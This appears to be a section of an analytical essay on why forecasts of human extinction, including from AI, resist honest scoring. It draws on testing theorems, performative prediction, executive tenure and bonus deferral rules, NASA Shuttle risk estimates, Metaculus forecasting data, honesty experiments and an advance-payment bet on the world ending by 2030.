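One test of a weather forecaster compares her average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) explain in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* how she can pass it without knowing anything about weather. She keeps a running total of her forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. She forecasts a 100% chance of rain when the total is below zero, 0% when it is above zero, and 50% when it is exactly zero. Whatever the weather, the total stays within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 days her average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

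Calibration is a harder test, because it must hold separately for the days with a 30% forecast, the days with a 70% forecast and so on. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test too, if she picks some forecasts at random. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra 2011) proves a slightly weaker version of that result, using a game in which Nature chooses the weather to make her look bad. If she knew the odds Nature was using, she could forecast those odds and be calibrated. By the minimax theorem, which applies to games of this kind, she can do as well without knowing Nature's strategy if she chooses the right random strategy of her own. That strategy keeps her calibrated, with near certainty, whatever the weather.

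Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. A tester could examine even-numbered days separately, or days that follow rain. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that one recipe can pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out. Sandroni then proved a more general result. If a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of periods and passes a true expert with, say, 95% probability, then someone who knows nothing can also pass it with 95% probability, whatever happens. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to testers with unlimited data, under three conditions:

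- The test rarely fails an expert who reports the true probabilities.
- The tester judges only by the outcomes so far and the forecasts the expert made along the way.
- The expert knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several.

Foster and Vohra remark that a test that must decide after one period has "little choice but to pass all forecasters". Suppose a tester accepts a 5% risk of failing an honest expert, and humanity survives the forecast period. She can't fail anyone who put the risk of extinction at 1%, 10% or 50%, because a test that failed them when humanity survived would have at least a 50% chance of failing an honest expert whose figure was correct.

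Heavier penalties don't help either. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, use an urn containing balls of n colours. The tester pays the expert to name a colour that he claims cannot be drawn, and fines him if it is drawn. With ten colours, a payment of $11 and a fine of $100, an expert who has looked inside names the rarest colour. It has at most a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, so he expects to gain at least $1. An expert who has never looked inside picks a colour at random. Whatever the urn contains, his pick has exactly a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, so he also expects to gain $1. A fine of $120 would deter him, but would also deter an expert who had looked inside and seen equal numbers of every colour.

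These theorems don't show that forecasters with good records are bluffing. They show that, when the conditions hold, a pass isn't proof of knowledge.

Testers can avoid the result by dropping one of its conditions. The most direct way is to require a complete theory at the start, including what the expert would forecast after every possible course of events. A tester can then count a claim such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after" against the expert before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test*. An expert with the true theory passes it with probability 1, while any random recipe for choosing a theory fails on some courses of events. But Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, and they do not recommend the test.

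A tester can also compare two experts by the probabilities they gave to the events that followed. According to work summarised by *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), if one expert knows the truth, the tester either identifies that expert or learns that the other's forecasts were also close to the truth. The quiet-years calculation uses the same comparison, so this test takes just as long for extinction.

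The remaining ways around this problem depend on particular circumstances. A tester can rule out some theories in advance, though a few of those may be true. She can also hope that the method for cheating takes too much computing power to use. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) found that requiring theories to be falsifiable can expose worthless ones if the informed expert can gather more information.

*Falsifiability* proves that no contract that pays an expert when events agree with the expert's theory can separate informed experts from ignorant ones, but a contract that penalises the expert when events refute the theory can. Extinction would refute a low estimate of extinction risk, but nobody would be left to collect the penalty.

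### Warnings that prevent the event

A period can also pass without a catastrophe because a warning led to precautions. Suppose an official reports a 20% chance of catastrophe, the government takes precautions, and the chance falls to 1%. If no catastrophe follows, people looking back tend to think the warning was wrong.

Some rules for acting on risk reports make an honest report impossible. Suppose the government takes those precautions whenever the reported risk is 10% or more. If the official says 20%, the true chance becomes 1%. If she says 1%, nobody acts and the true chance is 20%, so no figure she reports can be accurate. A ceiling on acceptable risk of the kind proposed for AI models creates this problem if the reported figure covers the risk after the government has responded. She can avoid the contradiction by reporting both the risk with precautions and the risk without them.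 But we can check only one of these figures against what happens, because the government either takes the precautions or it doesn't.

When the chance of an event responds smoothly to the forecast, at least one forecast will match the chance that results from it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point. In their example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run, so the newspaper could choose among three honest forecasts with very different consequences for the bank.

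When a forecast affects the outcome, the honest report generally doesn't get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, even if only one report is honest. Suppose the chance of an accident is 20% minus half of whatever an official reports. The only honest report is 13.3%, because it makes the chance 20 − 6.7 = 13.3%. Her expected penalty under the Brier score is then 0.116. If she reports 22.5%, people take more care, the chance falls to 8.75%, and her expected penalty falls to 0.099. She has an incentive to exaggerate because rarer accidents are easier to predict. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the best-scoring report was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points from the truth.

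They also found a partial solution for yes-or-no questions. If the forecast has only a limited influence on the event, they can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring report as close to honest as they like. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. The solution also requires that the reporter care about the score whichever way the question resolves, so it doesn't work for extinction. If the accident in the example would kill everyone, the official does best to report zero. Nobody then takes precautions, and the chance of the accident stays at 20%, the highest it can be.

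If a warning leads to precautions and no catastrophe follows, later reviewers can't use the quiet years to decide whether the warning was justified. For example, an official might say the risk was 20% per year until the precautions cut it to 1%, while a critic says it was 1% all along. Both would give each year after the precautions a 99% chance of passing without a catastrophe, so those years can't support one claim over the other.

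## Reporters who leave before the horizon

A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 covers 74 years, and a chief executive, minister or regulator who issues one will hold the post for only a few of them. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the forecast, and most of them will come after the forecaster has left.

### How much of the horizon a tenure covers

If the annual hazard is a constant h, the chance of a disaster during a tenure of n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. For a hazard of 0.1% per year and a tenure of five years, the chance is about 0.5%. An executive who knows about this hazard and reports "no risk" has about a 99.5% chance of leaving before a disaster contradicts her, even if the disaster would leave survivors to blame her. Suppose the false report earns her $1 million and nobody can punish her once she has left. The fine for a disaster during her tenure would have to be about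 $200 million to cancel her expected gain.

Chief executives of large American companies last somewhat longer than five years on average. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) reports an average tenure of 8.5 years, though nearly 40% of those who left in 2025 did so within five. A few very long tenures pull the average up. Chen (2026), in *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker*, counted 64 departures from 500 large companies, with an average tenure of 7.7 years and a median of 6.2. Worldwide, Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* reports an average of 7.1 years for those who left in 2025, down from 8.3 in 2021. But the decline hasn't been steady, and Ekdahl (2026), in *When Stable CEO Turnover Masks a Deeper Risk*, reports a rise from 6.6 to 9.0 years in Russell Reynolds' latest half-year count.

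People below the chief executive, who often write the risk reports, leave their posts sooner. According to QOSHE's *CEOs Stuck Around In A Tumultuous 2025* (2025), sitting chief executives of S&P 500 companies had served 7.6 years on average, and the other top executives 4.7. Turnover can be faster at AI laboratories. OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people, and both of the team's leaders had left the company by the end of May 2024. In government, an American president's term lasts four years, and a minister in a parliamentary system can lose the job in any reshuffle.

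The table gives the chance that a disaster happens within several periods.

| Period | Hazard 0.01% per year | Hazard 0.1% per year | Hazard 1% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 4.7 years (executives below the chief) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| 8.5 years (chief executives) | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| 74 years (2026 to 2100) | 0.7% | 7.1% | 52% |

These figures are for someone who reports on their first day in post. For someone who reports halfway through their tenure, the chance that the disaster happens before they leave is about half as large.

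### What impatience does to a forecast

A reporter who expects to be around for the result may still value a reward next month more than the same reward in ten years. Hoga and Lehmann worked out how this preference affects forecasts. They separate fixed-date events, such as an election, from open-date events, such as a volcanic eruption, which can happen at any time before a deadline. A forecaster can collect an early reward for an open-date event only if the event happens, because its absence can't be confirmed until the deadline.

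Their example is a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. Suppose each remaining game is a coin toss. Alice then has a 75% chance of winning the match, 50% in game two and 25% in game three. A forecaster gets her score as soon as the result is known, and she values a score after game two 20% more than one after game three. Only Alice can win the match in game two, so the forecaster gives extra weight to an Alice win, and her best report is 77.3%. For the same reason, her best report on whether Bob will win is 22.7%, although she believes the chance is 25%.

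Their theorem covers forecasters who give a whole timetable, meaning the probability F(t) that the event will have happened by each date t. The score adds up the squared errors of the timetable over the whole period, and the forecaster receives it when the event happens. If she discounts the future at a rate r, and T is the time at which the event happens or the period ends, her best timetable is

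G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)]

Here E is an average over her beliefs, and the vertical bar restricts it to cases where T has come by date t. Those early cases have lost less value to discounting, so the fraction is never below 1, and G is at least as high as F at every date. This holds for any pattern of discounting in which later rewards never count for more than earlier ones. Suppose an event is certain to happen within ten years and is equally likely at any moment. A forecaster who discounts at 10% a year does best to report a 62% chance that it will happen within five years, when she believes the chance is 50%. As her impatience grows without limit, her best report puts all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

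### The Metaculus data

Hoga and Lehmann tested this on Metaculus, which mostly rewards forecasters with points soon after a question resolves. They reviewed 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand and found 775 fixed-date events and 798 open-date events that could happen early but could not be ruled out early. They kept 202 forecasters who had made at least 80 forecasts of each type, covering at least 40 different events of each type. These forecasters had made about 215,000 forecasts in total.

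Forecasts of fixed-date events were close to calibrated. Events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time if the date was fixed and 17.1% of the time if it was open. After adjustment, events that happened 30% of the time had an average forecast of 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if it was open. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecasts were about 70% and 79%.

The two groups of questions cover different subjects. Elections account for a quarter of the fixed-date forecasts and under 3% of the others. When Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts by the same person and reweighted the questions across 80 topic labels, the gap hardly changed. It also remained when they kept only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last.

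It is less certain that impatience is the cause. For an event with a 70% chance, the open-date forecasts imply odds about 1.6 times those of the fixed-date forecasts. If the forecasters were maximizing their scores, they valued points for being right early about 60% more than points at the deadline. Half of the forecasts looked less than 118 days ahead, so that would be extraordinary impatience. People may instead expect change to come sooner than it does. Hoga and Lehmann reply that such a bias should not reverse on questions where the event can only be ruled out early, like Bob's victory. They also found 197 questions of this kind, mostly about sports competitions. Forecasts of these events were on average too low, as their theory predicts, but the pattern was less clear, and they considered the sample too small and narrow for the full analysis.

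They also think their study understates the problem, because many forecasters prefer to be honest and most long-range questions had not yet resolved. But their fitted lines nearly meet at low probabilities, where most forecasts of catastrophe fall. For events that happened 10% of the time, the fitted average forecast was about 14% if the date was fixed and 15% if it was open.

### Why the direction reverses for extinction

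Impatient forecasters report higher probabilities when the event would bring their payment forward, but extinction cancels the payment. The two effects can combine. For example, an official believes there is a 10% chance of a disaster in the next ten years, equally likely at any moment, and discounts future payments at 10% a year. She will receive a Brier score when the disaster happens, or after ten years if it doesn't.

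If the disaster would leave her and her money unharmed, a score received after it is worth on average 1.72 times as much to her as one received at the end of the forecast period, because it arrives sooner. This ratio is her catastrophe weight λ, and it makes her best report 16%. If the disaster would cut the value of money to a fifth, λ falls to 0.34 and her best report to 3.7%. If it would kill everyone, λ and her best report are both zero, however impatient she is. Her report exceeds her belief only if money keeps more than 58% of its value after the disaster.

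Now suppose she will leave in five years and ignores any score that arrives later. She cares only about the score she would receive if a disaster happened during her tenure, so her best report for a survivable disaster is 100%. For extinction, she will receive no score in office whether or not it happens, so the scoring rule gives her no reason to prefer one report over another. Her report then depends on other incentives, such as a bonus for getting a model released.

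Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. Two of them, raising later rewards and correcting the forecasts afterwards, need private information that a questioner lacks, just as she lacks λ, and raising rewards also makes the payments complicated to calculate. Hoga and Lehmann prefer the third, paying on a fixed date even if the event happens earlier, because it is simple. But a date near enough for forecasters to care about rules out long-term questions, and a series of dates gives only a coarse picture of the timing. A fixed date also can't stop the public from admiring a forecaster as soon as an early prediction comes true. The fourth remedy, offering no rewards or scores, gives up the check on accuracy, and it is hard to do, since reputation alone seems to have distorted the Metaculus forecasts.

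### Deferred bonuses and clawback in banking

A banker can collect bonuses on loans that go bad after he has left. Regulators responded to this problem after the financial crisis of 2007–08 by keeping part of bankers' pay at risk for years. Guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks, defines two tools for this. "Malus" lets a bank cut a bonus that it has promised but not yet paid. "Clawback" makes the banker return a bonus he has already received.

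Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's current *PRA Rulebook* (2025), a bank must hold back at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a senior risk-taker's bonus and 60% of anything above that for at least four years, releasing it no faster than in equal yearly parts. It must be able to claw back the whole bonus for at least seven years after awarding it, or ten for a senior manager under investigation, even if the banker has left. The grounds are misbehaviour, material error or a material failure of risk management.

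Until October 2025, banks had to defer part of the best-paid senior managers' bonuses for at least seven years and could pay none of the deferred part for the first three. On a bonus of £1 million, a bank had to hold back £600,000 under the old rules and must hold back £468,000 under the new ones. After the payment at the end of the third year, it would still have held at least £480,000 under the old rules but now has to hold only £117,000.

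The regulators gave their reasons in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025). In recent years, 70% of the adverse outcomes of risk-taking were discovered within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. Four years therefore misses about 30% of them, and the true share may be higher because any recent count omits problems that take ten years to appear. Hoga and Lehmann dropped some Metaculus questions from their data to avoid the same bias.

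The regulators also wanted to make British banks more competitive. Personnel Today's *Bankers' bonuses to be further deregulated* quotes Sam Woods, then the PRA's chief executive, saying that Britain had become "something of an outlier" in how long it deferred bonuses. In response to the extra risk, the PRA says that banks should freeze payments during investigations, and that clawback and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a bank, remain in place.

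That regime is getting looser too. National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) describes changes that took effect in April 2026 and larger ones that need new legislation. Mondaq's *The King's Speech* notes that no case has ever come under the regime's Duty of Responsibility, which was meant to make it easier to hold individuals to account. Regulators also change within a deferral period. Norman (2026) reports in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* that by October 2026, a year after the new rules, Katharine Braddick was setting out her own plans for the watchdog.

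### Managers who hide rare large losses

Longer deferral has a deeper weakness, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2007) found in the fees of investment managers. *The Hedge Fund Game* presents a "performance-mimicking" argument. In a simple version, a manager with no skill wants to look as if he can beat the market by 10% every year. Each year he makes a bet that has about a 91% chance of gaining 10% and about a 9% chance of losing everything. On average, the bet earns his investors nothing. But until he loses a bet, his record is identical to that of a manager who earned the 10% through skill, and he collects the same fees.

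He has a 62% chance of five good years in a row. If investors hold back this year's bonus for four years and cancel it if the fund collapses, he has a 68% chance of receiving it. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young find that such managers can capture a sizable share of the fees meant for skilled ones, even with postponed pay, clawbacks or penalties. In the version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2010), they conclude that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, and that postponing bonuses will not stop the gaming unless investors can see the managers' positions and strategies.

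An AI developer can unintentionally resemble the unskilled manager. If its models carry a 1% annual chance of a disaster, it has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. A much safer developer would have the same record and would have spent more on precautions. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to see their test results and safeguards, just as investors need to see what the fund holds.

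### Long deferral for AI executives

Deferring pay could still help against AI disasters that leave courts and banks working. Suppose a company holds back $10 million of an executive's pay and cancels it if the company's models cause such a disaster. The chance of that is 1% a year. Holding the money longer makes her more likely to lose it, but also makes her care less about it today. The table assumes that she discounts at 10% a year.

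| Years held | Chance of losing the money | Expected loss | Expected loss valued today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | $394,000 | $264,000 |
| 7 | 6.8% | $679,000 | $337,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | $956,000 | $352,000 |
| 20 | 18.2% | $1,821,000 | $246,000 |

Lengthening the deferral beyond about ten years weakens the incentive. Paying interest at the reporter's discount rate would fix this, and the new British rules let banks pay interest or dividends on deferred bonuses. An independent trustee would have to hold the money, because a company that caused a disaster might go bankrupt. Somebody would also have to decide whether the company's models had caused the disaster.

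Cancelling the money after any disaster gives the executive a reason to be careful but not to be honest, because she loses the same amount whether she reported a 10% risk or none. To reward honesty, the company could deduct $10 million times the Brier penalty on her forecast from the payout after ten years. If she believes the chance of a disaster in that time is 9.6%, reporting zero would cost her only about $91,000 more on average than reporting 9.6%. If a reassuring report would earn her $1 million, the fund would have to be about $109 million to keep her honest.

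The grounds for clawback in banking suggest a stronger penalty, in which she loses the whole $10 million only if investigators find, after a disaster, that she hid what she knew. Lying would then have an expected cost of $956,000, about ten times as much as before, and an honest executive would lose nothing. This depends on investigators finding the evidence, and Britain's record of pursuing individual bankers is not encouraging.

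None of this works for a terminal catastrophe, because the executive would lose her $10 million only in a world where it was already worthless. Holding the money for forty years or paying interest on it would not change that.

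## Which way the missing incentive pushes reports

Published forecasts of extinction aren't necessarily too low just because nobody can reward honest ones. Rewards that can be paid only to survivors push reports down. If nobody offers a reward at all, forecasters give up no reward by reporting honestly, and the direction of any error depends on what else they stand to gain or lose.

### Survivors' scores and private stakes

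Suppose an expert believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance. She dislikes misstating her belief, and her discomfort is k(p − q)², with k set at $100,000, so a report that is 10 percentage points off feels as bad as losing $1,000. A high number also costs her money, perhaps because it delays a product that her bonus depends on. Call this cost cp, with c at $10,000, or $100 for each percentage point she reports. If nobody scores her, her best report is

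p = q − c / 2k

which is 5%. If high numbers instead earn her $100 a point, by attracting attention or grants, c is negative and her best report is 15%.

Suppose a questioner promises to pay her $400,000 minus $400,000 times her Brier penalty. If the catastrophe would leave her and her money unharmed, the payment gives her more reason to report accurately, and her best report moves to within one point of her belief. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the payment moves her best report towards zero.

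| Best report for a belief of 10% | High numbers cost her | No private stake | High numbers pay her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody scores her | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Brier score, harmless event | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Brier score, extinction | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The dollar figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A score for an ordinary event counteracts private stakes whether they push a report up or down, but the same score for extinction lowers every report. In this example, the questioner would get more accurate answers from all three kinds of expert by not scoring them.

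### Who can be embarrassed

Few people have formal contracts like these, but public opinion creates a similar incentive. Suppose someone says in 2026 that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone by 2030, and a colleague says 0.1%. If humanity survives, people will remind him of his forecast in 2031, and hers will look right. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to criticise her. Survival is only about twice as likely under her forecast as under his, but people usually judge failed prophecies more harshly than that.

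Alarmed forecasters can protect themselves by lowering the probability, choosing a later date or giving no date. Fear of embarrassment therefore distorts the dates in forecasts as well as the probabilities. It puts little pressure on someone who says 5% by 2100, because almost nobody who hears that forecast will be alive then to ridicule it.

During the Apollo programme, NASA analysts put the chance of a successful Moon mission below 5%. Jones, who works at NASA, writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the administrator felt "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analysis. Apollo then lost no astronauts in space, which seemed to show that he was right to ignore the numbers, but Jones thinks the engineers were so careful because they feared the risk.

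### The Space Shuttle estimates

Congress had supported Apollo generously, but NASA's next crewed spacecraft, the Space Shuttle, was unpopular and often at risk of cancellation, so a high estimate of the chance of an accident could have ended the programme. In January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, and wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

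The Shuttle flew until 2011, with 133 successful missions and two losses. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' was. There is some doubt about the official figure, which NASA's director of shuttle operations remembered as 1 in 10,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, but even that would put the chance of two or more losses at only 1 in 11,000. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, calculated a risk of 1 in 85 for the Shuttle as it then was, with an uncertainty range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123.

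The managers were wrong, but the reason is less clear. Feynman suggested that they either wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or sincerely believed the figure because they and their engineers hardly communicated. Jones describes evidence for the first explanation. A safety study for a flight that would carry plutonium found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the analysts had set their own data aside, apparently at the sponsor's direction.

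The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the launch decision and favoured the second explanation. Jones reports that she first suspected misconduct but concluded that the managers had followed the rules as they understood them. They had seen damage to the booster seals on so many successful flights that they regarded it as normal.

The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines show a similar split. Feynman collected four figures for the chance that the engines would cause a failure:

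- NASA management said 1 in 100,000.
- Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000.
- NASA's own engineers at its Marshall centre said 1 in 300.
- An independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100.

The people with the most to lose from a high number gave the lowest ones. Four opinions are too few to establish a rule, but this is the pattern we would expect if personal stakes influenced the reports.

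Some of the optimism came from ignorance. NASA later used 30 years of flight data to recalculate the early risk. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), citing Florida Today, gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger disaster. On those figures, even the engineers had been about ten times too optimistic. The Shuttle's programme manager said that nobody could have known at the time. The recalculation may overstate the risk, since it implies only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the disaster without a loss.

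Hamlin (2011) adds in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and dropped sharply only after accidents had revealed the main dangers. In all, it fell by almost a factor of ten.

The Shuttle example is limited in two ways as evidence about forecasts of extinction. First, people survive the loss of a shuttle and can hold managers to account, so a missing penalty can't explain the managers' figure. This suggests that private interests, or wishful thinking, can outweigh a penalty that exists. Second, the case came to light because of a disaster. If an agency exaggerates a risk and nothing goes wrong, no presidential commission compares its estimates with the record.

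### Reporters who gain from a high number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think estimates of extinction risk from AI are more likely to be too high than too low. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their careers among others who believe it. In the smaller community that works on AI safety, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who already worry about extinction. No outcome will correct these biases, whereas a few elections would expose forecasters who always favoured the incumbent.

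These pressures are plausible, but the essay doesn't measure them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons for underestimation only in a footnote, where they call them less persuasive and outside the essay's scope, because people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That may be the right rule for a government, but it doesn't help determine which way the estimates are wrong.

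They also argue that we can't use track records to identify people who overestimate rare events. For example, two forecasters might know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never goes below 1%. If they forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

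The figure depends heavily on the two people answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and the noise from the other events cancels out. About 100,000 shared questions are enough under the logarithmic score, and only about 1,000 need to be about rare events. A tournament could conceivably ask that many, but not 1,000 questions that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that the record would be little evidence of how accurate a forecast of extinction is.

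They also argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score penalizes a report of zero so severely if the event happens. Strictly, she should report the average of her range, as they note elsewhere. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the average is 0.37%, well above the middle figure. For extinction, though, she would never receive the penalty for a low report, so the score would favor lower reports instead.

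Their main objection is that even a perfect incentive for honesty would only reveal what forecasters believe, without making those beliefs well founded. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can combine physics with thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones. For AI, there are no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters with proven records put it close to zero. Both groups had the same payment scheme, so incentives are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

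### Forecasts of exactly zero

Some participants in that tournament gave extinction a probability of exactly zero. There were five zeros among 157 forecasts of extinction from any cause, seven among 163 for AI and ten among 161 for nuclear war. Including a fourth question, on natural causes, there were 31 zeros in total, and forecasters with proven records gave 25 of them.

If forecasts of extinction are scored only when people survive, reporting zero gets the best score. The participants who reported zero understood scoring, but the extinction questions paid nothing for accuracy, so a zero earned them nothing. They may have meant that the probability was too small to bother with, though other participants gave figures as low as one in 100 billion. The zeros are consistent with either gaming a score or answering in a hurry.

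Forecasters on Metaculus's most active question about human extinction put the chance of it happening before 2100 at 0.3%. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared this with Metaculus's "Ragnarök" series. In that series, forecasters estimate the chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within five years, the chance that each of several causes would be responsible, and the chance that such a disaster would go on to kill at least 95% of people. Together, their answers implied a 12.2% chance of a 95% fall by 2100, or 3.7% when Metaculus gave more weight to forecasters with good records.

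In a later snapshot of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters gave a 30% chance of a 10% fall in population, a 37% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. Multiplying the three gives a 3.3% chance of a fall that large from AI alone, about ten times the forecast on the single question about extinction from all causes.

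The two sets of answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive. Both can be right if only about one in twelve such disasters goes on to kill the survivors. That would be easy to believe of a plague, but AI accounted for more than nine-tenths of the 3.7%, and an AI system that had killed 95% of humanity might well be able to kill the rest.

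The gap is in the direction that the catastrophe weight λ predicts. One Metaculus user, half joking, recommended entering the lowest possible number because nobody would care about the result after extinction. Others replied that the points hardly matter, since Metaculus won't resolve the question about a 95% fall until June 2101. One forecaster put the chance that the site would still exist and the user would be alive and still care about his points at about one in 10,000. Different people also answered each question. The gap is a reason to distrust the 0.3%, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberately misreported their forecast.

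### Honesty without a reward

Experiments show that people are less selfish than the simplest economic models assume, in which even a small private stake would decide every unscored report. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to it. The researchers can't tell whether any one participant lied, but they know what the average report should be if everyone is honest.

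For a six-sided die, honest reports average 3.5, and reports from a group of complete liars would average 6. Abeler and colleagues found results equivalent to an average of about 4.1, so participants gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the potential gain from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference. An expert who would benefit modestly from giving a low estimate may therefore still report something close to her belief, even if nobody will ever check her estimate.

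An AI developer has much more than $50 at stake, and two of the team's experiments suggest that honesty weakens in conditions like the developer's. In one, participants drew from an urn and earned more for reporting one of two results. When the researchers raised the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, which made a high report look less suspicious, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. In the other, participants lied less when the researchers could see the true draw. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

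A low estimate of extinction risk rarely looks like a lie, because many respected forecasters give one and nobody can see what the person reporting it believes. The experiments also tested individuals who knew exactly what number they had rolled, whereas a company's estimate passes through many people, each of whom can round a vague belief down a little without feeling dishonest.

### What is proved and what is predicted

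The proof of downward bias is only about incentives. It shows that a reporter who cares about nothing but a score awarded by survivors will report zero. Reporters can also have private reasons to report low numbers. The Apollo and Shuttle records show that officials suppressed or replaced numbers that could have hurt their programmes, but not how much of the managers' thousandfold underestimate came from incentives and how much from sincere error.

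A downward bias in published estimates of extinction from AI is predicted but not established. The zeros and the Metaculus gap fit it but have other explanations. Hoga and Lehmann, who made the best measurement of how incentives change forecasts, found an upward bias, but in forecasts of events that people survive. Some of the people with the most to lose from high estimates still give them, as Dario Amodei did with his 25%.

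Researchers could test at least the effect of a survivors' score by asking people for the chance that a machine will draw a black ball, and paying them for accuracy only if it draws a white one. If people reported their true beliefs anyway, a survivors' score would be less harmful in practice than in theory.

A regulator can reasonably suspect that a developer's low figure is below what its staff believe, and that a campaigner's high figure is above what the campaigner believes. But the regulator can't work out from these suspicions how much to correct either figure.

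## Payment in advance: bets and loans on the end of the world

A questioner can reward someone who expects extinction by paying her before it happens. If the world survives, she pays back more than she received. The argument that no formula can reward honesty about extinction does not apply here, because it covered only payments made after the horizon. A few people have made small bets of this kind, and the same idea leads to a payment rule that, in theory, makes honest reporting the best strategy for any level of risk.

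### Bets on 2030

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world does not count as ended while biological humans still live on the surface of the Earth. If either man dies, the bet passes to his heirs, though Yudkowsky's heir owes the money only if the inheritance exceeds $200. Caplan was willing to offer the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect if the world had ended.

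Neither man treated the bet as a measurement of the risk. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that interest rates, after inflation, would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 grows to $200 in 13 years. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that he had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked how it differed from an ordinary loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended.

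A commenter on the same post described a 2008 bet in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survived. He pointed out that the bet depends mostly on whether anyone builds such an AI.

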